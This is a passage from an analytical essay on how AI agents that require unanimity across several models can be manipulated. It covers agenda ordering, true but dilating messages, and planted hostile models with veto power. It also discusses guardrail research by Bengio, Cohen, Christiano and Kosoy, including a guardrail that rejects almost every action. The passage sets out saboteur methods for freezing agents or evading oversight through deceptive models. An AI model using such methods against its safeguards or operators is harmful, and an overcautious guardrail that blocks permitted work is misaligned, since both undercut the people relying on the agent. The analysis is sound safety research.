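If the agent evaluates everything correctly, the guarantee about later defaults holds for any menu, so no menu can leave it unanimously worse off than it began. Majority voting has no such protection. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies and three voters, whose rankings run from best to worst:

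| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |

The group starts at z, and an agenda setter proposes y, then x, then w. Each proposal beats the previous option by two votes to one, yet all three voters rank w below z. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a setter can exploit cycles like this if voters consider only the current vote.

In the 2022 model, voters foresee later proposals, but the setter still gets her favourite policy, w, as long as she has at least three rounds and can adapt each proposal to the votes so far. In general, this requires that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer.

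A veto stops the sequence at the first step, because voter 1 prefers z to y. The general result of Ali, Bernheim and colleagues extends to rules much stricter than a simple majority, but only if no voter has a veto. It applies to problems in which the setter can take something from one voter and share it among everyone else. With nine voters, the setter can get her favourite policy within three rounds if a proposal needs six votes, and within nine rounds if it needs eight. If a proposal needs all nine votes, she can no longer count on getting that policy.

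A setter can't take property from the models in a model set, but it can use a side bet to similar effect. A clause that pays the factory when the new supplier is late, and charges it when the supplier is punctual, raises a contract's value under Q and lowers it under P. If an operator needed only most of the models to agree, it could use such clauses to gain the agreement of some by making the contract worse under others. Under the unanimity rule, it has to keep the contract's value above the default's under every model.

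The operator can still get the agent to accept any outcome that every model rates above the default, (0, 0), by offering it as the only alternative. A sequence of offers gives the operator no further control, because its final outcome also beats the original default and the operator could have offered it at the start. So the operator decides whether the agent ends up with (+3, +3), (+1, +1) or barely more than (0, 0), all of which are improvements under the rule.

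### Offers the agent can't evaluate

The factory agent knows what each offer is worth under each of its models, but in *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), the party that has to approve a proposal may be unable to evaluate it. A proposer privately sees a set of feasible policies and puts one forward. The responder then approves it or keeps the status quo, which is worth 0 to both.

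In the paper's main example, each policy has a value x, drawn at random with an average of 1. The proposer gets x and the responder gets 2 − x, so about 86% of policies benefit both. If the responder can never evaluate the proposal, the proposer picks the policy with the largest x. With three policies to choose from, the largest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83, which leaves the responder a small expected gain. With four, it averages about 2.08, so the responder would expect a loss and does better to refuse.

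Suppose instead that there are eight policies and the responder can evaluate a quarter of the proposals. The proposer's offer then benefits both sides about 84% of the time, but the responder approves only about 17% of the proposals it can't evaluate, and around two-thirds of all proposals fail. If the responder approved more of them, the proposer would be too tempted to cherry-pick. Picking one of the eight policies at random would raise the proposer's expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03.

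The factory agent is like a responder who can always evaluate an offer. It has no reason to distrust offers, but it can still lose most of the gain to the proposer. In the same example with eight policies, a proposer who offered only policies that benefit both sides would get 1.47 on average, and the responder would get 0.53. The responder's share approaches zero as the number of policies grows. Riders split the gain in a similar way.

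The distrust matters when the agent can't check what is in a package, such as a long contract or a large piece of code. Unlike a unanimity agent, the responder in the model has a single set of beliefs and approves some proposals at random. If even one of a unanimity agent's models keeps predicting cherry-picking, the agent will block every such package, however the operator behaves. An honest operator with many options to choose from could therefore cause a freeze unintentionally.

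### Checking, bargaining and waiting

An agent could evaluate every combination of a package's components. For A, B and R there are seven combinations, and both models rate A and B without R above the full package. With 20 components, there would be more than a million. Checking them helps only if the agent can accept part of the offer. If the operator insists on all or nothing, refusing leaves the agent at (0, 0), which both models rate below the full package's (+1, +1).

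A stricter agent could refuse any package with a component that every model rates as harmful. The operator can get round this by folding the fee into the price of the insurance. The insurance is then worth (−3, +2), which Q rates as beneficial, so every component has at least one model in its favour, and the total is still (+1, +1). The agent could require unanimous approval for each component, but then it could never accept A and B. Jones and colleagues recommend issue-by-issue voting whenever everyone's preferences are known, which makes sense if the aim is to follow the majority on each issue, but under the unanimity rule it leaves the agent stuck with the default on every issue where the models disagree.

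The agent could also counter-offer A and B without the fee. The operator should agree if it would still gain from the deal and believes that the agent will otherwise refuse. But an agent that simply follows the unanimity rule will take (+1, +1) over nothing, and an operator who knows this has no reason to drop the fee. To bargain effectively, the agent would have to commit in advance to refusing some offers that all its models approve. Ali, Mihm and Siga find that a similar commitment can help the responder, and sometimes the proposer too, because it makes cherry-picking less tempting. As with the charges on the old contract, though, refusing is a mistake when the cost is genuine. If R is the true cost of freight, the agent forgoes a gain of 1 by refusing.

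Counter-offers are a more promising defence against manipulation through the order of options. An agent that already holds (+2, +2) could propose a coin toss between (+5, +1) and (+1, +5). Both models would approve, since the toss has an expected value of (+3, +3). Both offers must still be open, and the agent must commit to the result in advance, because either outcome is worse than (+2, +2) according to one of the models.

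If the agent instead waits until it has seen the full menu, (+2, +2) loses the advantage of coming first. The choice then depends on the agent's rule for ranking options that all beat the default. Ranking them by the plain average of P and Q, for example, would eliminate (+2, +2) and leave the other two tied.

Waiting doesn't automatically solve the problem of A and B, even if the agent knows that both are coming. Elga originally wrote that an agent that maximises its worst case could also refuse both of his bets, but *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) withdraws this claim for agents that look ahead. In the factory example, after making the switch, a worst-case maximiser would have a lowest figure of −1, and buying the insurance would raise it to +3. The agent can predict that it will buy the insurance, so it makes the switch.

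A unanimity agent can't rely on itself in this way. After the switch its default would be (+4, −1), and P would veto the insurance because it lowers P's figure from 4 to 3. Q can predict this, so it vetoes the switch. The agent avoids this freeze only if it approves the two purchases as a single plan and treats that plan as its new default. Skipping the insurance would then raise P's figure from 3 to 4 but lower Q's from 3 to −1, so Q would veto the change, and the same inertia that caused the freeze would keep the agent to its plan.

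The operator chooses which options appear on even a full menu. Ali, Mihm and Siga consider requiring the proposer to offer two options instead of one. A responder who can never evaluate anything then accepts when there are up to six feasible policies, rather than three, because the proposer has to include its second-best choice. But if the responder can sometimes evaluate, the proposer can include one good option for when it does and fill the rest of the menu with bad ones. When the responder can evaluate a quarter of the time and there are eight or more policies, the two-option menu lowers the approval rate from about a third to about a quarter. When the number of policies is very large, a responder who can't evaluate will trust the menu only if it includes at least about 37% of them.

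The operator can also set a deadline. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues find that an agenda setter benefits from a deadline, and so has a reason to invent one, because endless reconsideration would weaken her control. A deadline works more simply against a unanimity agent. If (+2, +2) expires before the other offers arrive, the agent has to decide on it without seeing them, and the operator regains the advantage of going first.

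## Evidence that makes models disagree whatever it shows

The manipulations described so far change the default or the options offered, but not the value of each option under each model. True information can change those values, and a good option can lose its unanimous approval whatever the information turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation, where evidence widens the range of probabilities across the set of models and the opposite evidence would have widened it too.

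### A fair coin and a true message

Somebody has tossed a fair coin, and the agent may bet on it. The bet gains 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The default is not to bet, which is worth 0. Every model gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +1 under all of them, and the agent would take it.

Let E be an event unrelated to the coin, such as a particular ship having docked yesterday. The models put the probability p of E anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Before betting, the agent learns whether there was a match or a mismatch. A match means that the coin landed heads and the ship docked, or that the coin landed tails and the ship didn't dock. Either of the other two combinations is a mismatch.

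Under a model that gives E probability p, a match with heads has probability 0.5p and a match with tails has probability 0.5(1 − p). These add up to 0.5 whatever p is, so

P(heads | match) = 0.5p / 0.5 = p.

A mismatch means heads without E or tails with E, so

P(heads | mismatch) = 0.5(1 − p) / 0.5 = 1 − p.

Both p and 1 − p range from 0.1 to 0.9, so after either message the probability of heads, q, can be anywhere in that range. The bet is worth 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1, which now ranges from −0.6 to +2.6. Because the bet has negative value under some models, the agent stays at its default.

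Each model behaves normally on its own. The model with p = 0.1 lowers its probability of heads to 0.1 after a match and raises it to 0.9 after a mismatch, and the two average out to the 1/2 it started with. Gong and Meng (2017) point out in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that a single precise model has to work like this: if one finding makes an event more likely, the opposite finding must make it less likely. The range widens both times because the lowest probability of heads comes from the model with p = 0.1 after a match and from the model with p = 0.9 after a mismatch.

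### When evidence dilates

For a formal definition, take an event A and a set of possible messages, exactly one of which will arrive. The messages dilate A if, for every message b,

min P(A | b) < min P(A) ≤ max P(A) < max P(A | b),

where the minimum and maximum run over the model set. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, credit Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman with the first systematic study, published in 1993, and trace the first mention in print to a 1974 reply by the statistician I. J. Good.

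Seidenfeld and Wasserman's theorems connect dilation to correlation. Under each model, A and the message b are positively correlated if the probability that both occur, divided by the product of their separate probabilities, is above 1, and negatively correlated if it is below 1. For heads and a match, this ratio is 0.5p / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2p, so it runs from 0.2 to 1.8. Dilation requires A and b to be negatively correlated under the models at the bottom of the new range and positively correlated under those at the top. It is guaranteed if, for each message, the correlation is negative under some model at the bottom of the *old* range and positive under some model at the top. All the models start at 1/2 for the coin, so each is at both ends of the old range, and one model on each side of p = 0.5 is enough to guarantee dilation.

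So dilation can't occur if every model treats the message as independent of A. This condition is easy to misapply to the coin. The coin is independent of the ship, but only the model with p = 0.5 treats it as independent of whether the two match.

Ordinary information can also make models disagree whatever it shows. In a standard example by Peter Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first, but nobody knows how. Learning the second result changes the probability of heads on the first from exactly 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1. Gong and Meng describe a trial in which two patients receive two treatments at random. By symmetry, each patient has an even chance of improving more than the other until the assignment becomes known. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) describes a doctor who is deciding between flu and tuberculosis and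 learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but the doctor doesn't know which. In all three cases, someone learns an ordinary fact without knowing how it bears on the question, so an agent that reads widely could come across such facts without any attacker.

### What the sender has to know and control

To freeze the agent on purpose, the sender has to know whether the coin and the ship match, but it needn't know about either separately. It doesn't have to lie or hope for a particular answer. Attackers of trained systems usually tamper with an input, but here the message would pass a check that it is genuine and accurate.

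The sender also needs to know roughly where the agent's models disagree and what the bet pays. This bet breaks even when heads has probability 1/4, so a freeze is certain only if some model puts E at 0.25 or less and another puts it at 0.75 or more. The factory agent's two models put the new supplier's chance of punctual delivery at 90% and 40%. If the sender uses that delivery as its E, a match makes the bet worth +2.6 and +0.6, and the agent accepts. A mismatch makes it worth −0.6 and +1.4, and the agent refuses. The range of probabilities widens in both cases, but the agent freezes only half the time. A more generous bet is harder to block. If the bet gained 19 or lost 1, it would break even at 5%, and the agent would accept it even if its models' probabilities ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

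The message must also arrive before the agent has committed itself, and the agent must have no way to find out about E. If it can look up the ship's arrival, the message becomes valuable, because the two facts together reveal how the coin landed. The agent would then bet only on heads, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 = +1.5 under every model, compared with +1 if it had heard nothing. A single quick check, of the kind SafeCommit allows, is therefore enough to make the attack help the agent, so a careful saboteur will choose an E that nobody can check in time.

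### Paying not to know

An agent that understands its own rule can foresee this. Without the message, it will take a bet worth +1 under every model. With the message, it will refuse the bet whatever the message contains, and get 0. All its models therefore agree that hearing the message would leave it 1 worse off, so it would pay any amount below 1 to avoid hearing it. Someone who can send such messages could charge the agent for not sending them.

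Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with a familiar result by Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good. If an agent has one model and maximises expected utility, free information is worth having before a final decision, because at worst the agent can do what it would have done anyway.

That result still holds for each of the agent's models separately. An agent that used only the model with p = 0.1 would decline after a match and bet after a mismatch, when the bet is worth +2.6. On average it would get 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2.6 = +1.3, so the message would be worth +0.3 to it. The message would also be worth +0.3 to an agent that used only p = 0.9, and nothing to one that used only p = 0.5. The loss comes from requiring all the models to agree after the message arrives.

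The value of information to an agent with a set of models therefore depends on its decision rule and on when it applies that rule. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) measures the gain from being able to choose a plan before a message arrives, where a plan assigns an action to each possible message. One such plan is to ignore the message. Iskandar proves that for a worst-case maximiser, the value of perfect information measured this way is never negative.

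The value of information can be surprisingly large for an agent that maximises its worst-case payoff. In one of Iskandar's examples there are two actions and two states of the world. Each action gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other, and the model set contains every probability from 0 to 1. Under any single model, learning the state is worth between 0 and 1. For the worst-case maximiser it is worth 2, because it raises the payoff the agent can guarantee from −1 to +1. If the agent may also toss a coin to choose between the actions, it can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 without information, so the value falls to 1.

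Iskandar also notes that rules which leave several options unranked don't produce a single value of information unless the analyst adds some convention. The unanimity rule is one of these, and it yields one value per model. Checking only the extreme models isn't enough for the value of information, although it is when the agent decides on a bet. In Iskandar's worked decision problem, the value of perfect information is at most £349 under the extreme models, but £514 under a mixture of them.

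### Choosing a plan before the message arrives

The coin-betting agent has four plans to choose from before it hears anything.

| Plan | Value if p = 0.1 | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the message | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Bet only after a match | −0.3 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Bet only after a mismatch | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first plan beats never betting under every model, so the unanimity agent adopts it. If the plan then counts as the agent's default, the agent keeps it by inertia. Even after hearing of a match, it won't drop the bet, because doing so would lose 2.6 under p = 0.9. The same message therefore keeps the agent out of the bet if it arrives before the agent commits to the plan, and in the bet if it arrives afterwards.

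Grünwald and Halpern prove a more general result. Their agent knows the overall probability of some outcome but nothing about how an observation relates to it, and its losses depend only on the outcome. The plan with the best worst case is then to ignore the observation and take whatever action was best beforehand. That action has the same expected loss under every model, because the overall probability of the outcome is the same in all of them. In one of the models the observation is irrelevant, and under that model no other plan can do better. The same reasoning applies to the coin, where the message is irrelevant under the model p = 0.5.

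Their main example shows how updating can make an agent's predictions worse. An agent has to predict whether an event with a known probability of 1/3 will happen. If it always predicts "no", it is wrong a third of the time. If it updates on an observation of unknown relevance, its range of probabilities for the event widens to everything from 0 to 1. An agent that maximises its worst-case result can then do no better than guess at random, so it is wrong half the time. If the event's probability were close to 0, an agent that ignored the observation would hardly ever be wrong, while one that used it would still be wrong half the time.

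Their proof assumes that the payoffs don't depend on the observation. In the coin example, the sender can control the message but not the bet. If the sender can also look at the coin before deciding whether to offer a bet, and offers one only on tails, then an agent that always accepts loses 1 every time. The agent should have treated the offer itself as evidence of tails. They also assume that the agent knows nothing about how the observation and outcome are related. They find that with partial knowledge, the right response depends on what kind of adversary the agent faces.

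In practice, an agent also has to anticipate the kinds of message it may receive and decide which to ignore. "Bet whatever you hear" is a good plan if the news is about matches, but a terrible one if the news is that the coin landed tails. An agent that browses the web can't anticipate every kind of message.

### Reasonable caution or a defect?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's beliefs should dilate at all. Pedersen and Wheeler discuss a version in which E is the event that a second coin, of unknown bias, lands heads. Roger White regards this case as a decisive objection to representing beliefs by sets of probabilities. The agent knows that the first coin is fair, and it seems odd that the agent could learn anything about that coin from hearing that the result matches something it knows nothing about. James Joyce replies that the message is highly relevant. To treat it as irrelevant,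 the agent would have to set the probability of heads given a match to exactly 1/2 under every model, and nothing in its evidence justifies that.

Joyce's side has a strong argument from consistency. Once the agent knows there was a match, heads and E are either both true or both false, so a bet on heads is also a bet on E. Even before the message, the agent would have refused a bet on E at these odds, because under p = 0.1 it is worth −0.6. If the agent ignored the message, it would accept the bet on heads and refuse the bet on E, although the two are certain to pay the same.

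A match makes the coin's probability vague and leaves the ship's as vague as before. A fair coin matches the ship half the time whether or not the ship docked, so a match is no evidence about the ship. By the same arithmetic as before, the probability of E given a match is 0.5p / 0.5 = p, so the agent's opinion of the ship doesn't change. But a match is evidence about the coin, because a model that expects the ship to have docked also expects a match more often after heads than after tails.

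Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right. They argue that one can build a set of models in which the coin and the message are dependent but the message doesn't change the estimate for the coin. They offer this set as proof that sets of probabilities are flexible, without insisting that it's the correct account of the case. They call dilation "improper" when it arises only because the modeller left out something the agent knew about irrelevance. Their set of models gives little help to an agent that keeps every p from 0.1 to 0.9, treats the coin and the ship as independent, and updates each model by Bayes' rule. For that agent, the message changes the estimate for the coin in every model except p = 0.5.

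The consistency argument defends the agent's final beliefs, but it doesn't remove the loss of 1, which was predictable under every model. A plan made in advance avoids the loss without changing the agent's beliefs, so one can accept Joyce's view of the evidence and still think it a defect to let the bet go. This may not satisfy someone who judges plans by a standard other than the worst case. Seidenfeld rejects the worst case as the right test, and Grünwald and Halpern concede that its suitability is unclear.

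### Other ways of updating

Designers could instead change how the agent learns, for example by using the maximum-likelihood rule, which keeps only the models that gave the message the highest probability. This doesn't help with the coin, because every model gives a match a probability of 1/2, so the rule eliminates none of them.

Gong and Meng compare ordinary model-by-model updating with two other rules, one of them by the statistician Arthur Dempster. Dempster's rule divides the highest probability that any model gives to A and the message together by the highest probability that any model gives to the message. The two probabilities may come from different models. The result is the new upper limit on the probability of A, and the same calculation for "not A" gives the lower limit.

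They apply the rules to an example from Andrew Gelman. The world's greatest boxer is to fight the greatest wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin, and a witness to both events reports a match, meaning that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Suppose the model set allows every possible relationship between the coin and the fight. Model-by-model updating then widens the probability of heads from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Dempster's formula divides the highest probability of getting both heads and a match, which is 1/2, by the highest probability of a match, which is 1, so the upper limit for heads is 1/2. The upper limit for tails is also 1/2, so the probability of heads stays at exactly 1/2.

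This would prevent the freeze, but the formula also puts the boxer's chance of winning at exactly 1/2, although the agent has learned nothing about boxing. Before the message, a bet that gains 3 if the boxer wins and loses 1 otherwise had an expected value anywhere from −1 to +3, depending on the model, so the agent would have refused it. After the message, the expected value is +1 and the agent accepts, so a sender could still use a coin to manipulate the agent by making its models agree.

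Gong and Meng show another weakness of model-by-model updating. If it starts with no prior information, it can't learn anything from data, however strong the data are. Gong and Meng conclude that no automatic rule can settle these cases, because each rule fills the gap in the model with its own assumptions.

Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability avoids dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but it departs from Bayes' rule. Another approach puts probabilities on the models. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, give the agent confidences about its confidences, and conjecture that the highest levels of these converge on a uniform distribution over the original models. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, it averages 0.5 and the message leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Grünwald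 and Halpern find that an agent with a uniform prior over the unknown relationship also ignores the observation at first. After a few data points it starts using the observation and may do worse than if it had kept ignoring it, though with plenty of data it does well. But an agent that acts on an average no longer needs its models to agree, so it loses the protection that unanimity was meant to provide.

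Waiting for more evidence sometimes resolves the disagreement. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, describe the usual Bayesian reassurance that initial differences of opinion disappear in the long run. This doesn't help with a single ship on a single day, and *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some statistical models dilation persists even as the data accumulate without limit.

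### Ambiguity as a strategy

Economists have studied senders who use dilation deliberately. The receivers in these studies are mostly worst-case maximisers, but this makes little difference here, because a worst-case maximiser also refuses the coin bet once the lowest figure drops to −0.6.

Subir Bose and Ludovic Renou (2014) consider a designer who wants to allocate something among people with private information, after a mediator exchanges deliberately ambiguous messages with them. Dorian Beauchêne, Jian Li and Ming Li (2019) study persuasion in which a sender commits in advance to a possibly ambiguous method of producing messages. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, the motivating examples in both papers involve messages that may or may not be truthful. Both papers assume model-by-model updating, and their results depend crucially on dilation.

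The sender's own reliability can take the place of E. Shishkin and Ortoleva give an example in which a ball is equally likely to be red or blue, and a message names its colour. Under the agent's models, the chance that the message is truthful is 80%, 50% or 20%. Whether the message is "red" or "blue", the probability of red then lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A bet that gains 3 on red and loses 1 on blue was worth +1 before the message and is now worth between −0.2 and +2.2, so the agent refuses it. A sender can therefore keep the agent at its default by being vague about whether it tells the truth, provided the agent's models give both possibilities substantial weight.

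*Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) summarises this line of theory as showing that vague language can also improve outcomes by reducing conflicts of interest.

### Whether people respond this way

Shishkin and Ortoleva tested the prediction on Princeton students and analysed 89 students' answers. Each student chose one of two colours and stated how much a $20 bet on it was worth. The ball was drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. In another round, a computer named the ball's colour before the student valued the bet. Whether the computer told the truth depended on a chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, in unknown proportions. Students had to click on the named colour to show they had seen the message. To measure how much they valued the information, the experiment also had them choose between having and not having such a message when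 it came with a prize up to $5 higher or lower.

Judged by a comparison of bets on known and unknown urns, 35 students were averse to ambiguity, 37 were neutral and 17 were ambiguity-seeking. If beliefs dilate, the averse students should value the bet less after either message and should pay to avoid hearing one. But 57% of them didn't change their valuation, 31% lowered it and 11% raised it. About half gave the information zero value, and 37% gave it a negative value. With two outliers excluded, more strongly averse students didn't reliably react more.

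The 17 ambiguity-seekers did respond roughly as predicted. 59% raised their valuations, and the average valuation across the whole group rose by $2.20. But the group was small, and most of them also put no value on the information, which the theory doesn't predict. Errors in the first question could also have made some students look more ambiguity-seeking than they were and exaggerated their reactions. The published version, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023), reports the same overall pattern.

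Kellner and colleagues found a significant effect of ambiguous messages on some of their subjects, so the question is still open. But whatever the answer is for people, a program that applies Bayes' rule to each of its models will dilate, because dilation follows from the arithmetic.

Shishkin and Ortoleva offer two explanations for the ambiguity-averse students' indifference. The students may have been following a plan made in advance, as in an updating rule by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff. That rule predicts that ambiguity-averse people won't react and that ambiguity-seekers will. Or the students may have decided whether a message was worth processing before they let it affect their beliefs. A designer could build either behavior into an agent, but the second is riskier, because an agent allowed to skip evidence it expects to be harmful has a motive to avoid evidence it ought to see.

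## One dissenting model as a veto

Dilation makes honest models disagree, but a saboteur that controls one model in the set doesn't need it. That model can rate every alternative below the default, which keeps the agent on the default. How long this lasts depends largely on whether the agent ever learns that the ratings were wrong.

### Which theories count

Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors describe a guardrail that judges each action by a plausible but pessimistic theory. To explain it, they imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member when they correctly predict harm. If the committee instead uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true risk can't exceed that estimate. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail also needs a test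 for which ones to admit.

The guardrail gives each theory a prior weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest. A theory is in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose four theories have weights of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and α is 0.1. The third theory is in the set, because 15 is more than a tenth of 95, but the fourth isn't, because 5 is less than a tenth of 100. If α were 0.04, the fourth would be in the set too. The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives for an action, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a fixed limit. With the fourth theory in the set, its 5% of the weight could be enough to block an action that is perfectly safe according to the other three.

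Theories with so little weight are included because one of them may be true. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory probably stays in the set at every step if α is small enough, and as long as it does, the guardrail never underestimates the harm. To keep the chance of failure to 1%, α has to be below 1% of the true theory's prior weight. If that prior weight is one in 1,000, α must be below one in 100,000. A planted theory with one 100,000th of the total weight would then have a full veto.

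Evidence won't necessarily remove a hostile theory. The ratio between two theories' weights changes only when they give different probabilities to something the agent observes. Suppose a hostile theory makes the same predictions as the true one, except that it expects a disaster if the factory switches supplier. If it starts with a tenth of the true theory's weight, that ratio stays the same for as long as nobody switches. Once all the other theories have lost their weight, the hostile theory holds 1/11 of the total, or about 9%, and its veto prevents the switch that would show it is wrong.

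The same persistence can be useful. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when the system *records* harm. While the recording works, no observation can distinguish the two theories, so a small enough α will probably keep both in the set. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, that theory can block the agent's first attempt to tamper. A designer who removed every theory that the data couldn't confirm would lose this protection.

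### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a standard learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms", like those of a slot machine, and receives rewards. Each of the ten arms has some of ten features, and its reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, plus random noise. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

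Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action. Few episodes ended in an explosion, but the agent also earned little, even when the limit on acceptable harm was fairly high. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like a simpler one that averaged the harm estimates of all the theories, and sometimes did worse, with both more explosions and lower rewards.

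The guardrail in this experiment could reject every arm even though nobody had planted a hostile theory. Before the first reward, the possible lists include one on which every feature pays, which makes each arm look as dangerous as it could be. If the guardrail rejects all the arms at that point, the agent never gets the evidence that would rule the list out. A larger α avoids this, but the proof guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024, the prior weight of each list. In practice, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the guarantee required, but mostly for the safer arms. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

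The revised version of the paper lists overcaution as its first open problem. Some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. One remedy the paper suggests is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to the agent.

### Asking a human when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that relies on such a person. The learner imitates a human demonstrator, and it selects its plausible models of that human with the same α test. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives to the human taking that action. These probabilities often add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the learner defaults to asking the human to act.

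Suppose two models both assign a 90% probability to the human choosing action A and 10% to action B. The learner picks A and B at those rates and never asks the human. Now add a hostile model that assigns 100% to B. The lowest probability from any model is now 0 for A and 10% for B, so the learner picks B 10% of the time and asks the other 90%.

A hostile model tends to lose weight when it uses this veto. The learner updates its models on whatever the human does, so if the human chooses A, a model that gave A zero probability loses all its weight. A model that disagrees less strongly keeps its influence longer. If it gives A a probability of 45%, the learner asks the human 45% of the time, and each time the human chooses A, the model's weight halves relative to the other models. (It gains weight when the human chooses B, but that happens less often.) A guardrail that blocks an action isn't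 tested this way, because nobody sees what the action would have done.

In a toy simulation, the human chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the learner had 531,441 possible models of those choices. Over 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times on average, or roughly once every 25 client requests. Clients would quit if given clearly wrong recommendations, but none did in 20 runs. The simulation used an α of 10⁻¹⁴, and none of the models was hostile.

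Cohen presented the work on the forum LessWrong as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Inner alignment is the problem that training may select a model with aims of its own, which predicts well only until predicting badly would serve those aims. As long as the set includes the true model of the human, the probability that the learner takes an action without asking is never higher than the probability that the human would take it. A hostile model can therefore make the learner ask more often, but can't make the learner do something the human would never do.

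That protection disappears if α is too large. In *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*, Koen Holtman imagines 10 billion equally weighted models and an α of one in 10,000. The test then admits only 10,000 models, with ties broken arbitrarily, so the chance that the true model is among them is one in a million. If the others all turn hostile at once and agree on killing the human, the learner goes ahead, and nobody is left to answer its questions. With α below one in 10 billion, every model stays in the set and the true model's dissent forces a question. A designer therefore can't safely raise α just to take the veto away from hostile models with little weight, because the true model may have equally little.

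### One false alarm each

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to Cohen's post with a case in which the learner has to ask a huge number of questions. Suppose there are N hypotheses about the human, one of them correct, and N decisions that could be catastrophic. On one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each other decision, a different wrong hypothesis implies that the correct action would be catastrophic, and the rest predict correctly.

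At the outset, every decision looks the same, with one hypothesis disagreeing with the other N − 1. The learner can't ignore the dissenter, because on one occasion the dissenter is right. It has to keep asking questions, and each answer eliminates the hypotheses that were wrong. With ten hypotheses, it may need nine questions to find the correct one.

The number of questions becomes a problem when N is large. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, N is 1 divided by the prior probability of the correct one. Christiano thinks this probability is likely below 1 divided by 2 to the power of 100 trillion.

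Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad, and said the bound he had proved was even worse. But he doubted that a learner would start out near the worst case, because many wrong hypotheses fail together at first. He guessed that at least half of those with more prior weight than the truth would fail to predict even an ordinary paragraph of text. As long as each observation removes half of those remaining, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of N. The learner needs a separate question for each hypothesis only later, when those left can all predict well and make mistakes on purpose.

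A saboteur can go straight to that later stage by planting models that predict well until a chosen moment, and can leave out the catastrophic decision because the false alarms alone make the learner ask.

### Ignoring light dissent

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with a rule that overrides small amounts of dissent. She simplified the problem to two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that make definite predictions. Let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the total for 1. The learner

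- outputs 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0;
- outputs 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0;
- asks the human otherwise.

Here ε is an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the hostile hypotheses. If one action leads by more than ε, it would still lead without their support, so they can't have decided the outcome. (A rule that needs only four of five models to agree also overrides a lone dissenter, but it counts models instead of weighing them.)

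Kosoy also assumes that the correct hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and she discards any hypothesis with less at the start. The learner then asks on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. The logarithm comes from the early rounds, when much more than ε of the weight survives. The learner asks only when the two sides are within ε of each other, so each answer in these rounds removes about half of the surviving weight. Once that weight falls to about ε, at most about ε/δ hypotheses are left, and each question removes at least one.

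Suppose ε is 0.1% and δ is 0.001%. The early rounds take about ten questions, because halving the weight ten times reduces it about a thousandfold, and the later rounds take about 100. With 100,000 equally weighted hypotheses, Christiano's case could have taken nearly 100,000 questions.

At the start, a lone dissenter with 0.001% of the weight has no effect. But the rule doesn't scale the remaining weights up as hypotheses fail, so it takes less and less dissent to make the learner ask. When only 0.15% of the original weight is left and a hostile group holds 0.03%, the other hypotheses hold 0.12%. The difference of 0.09% is less than ε, so the learner has to ask.

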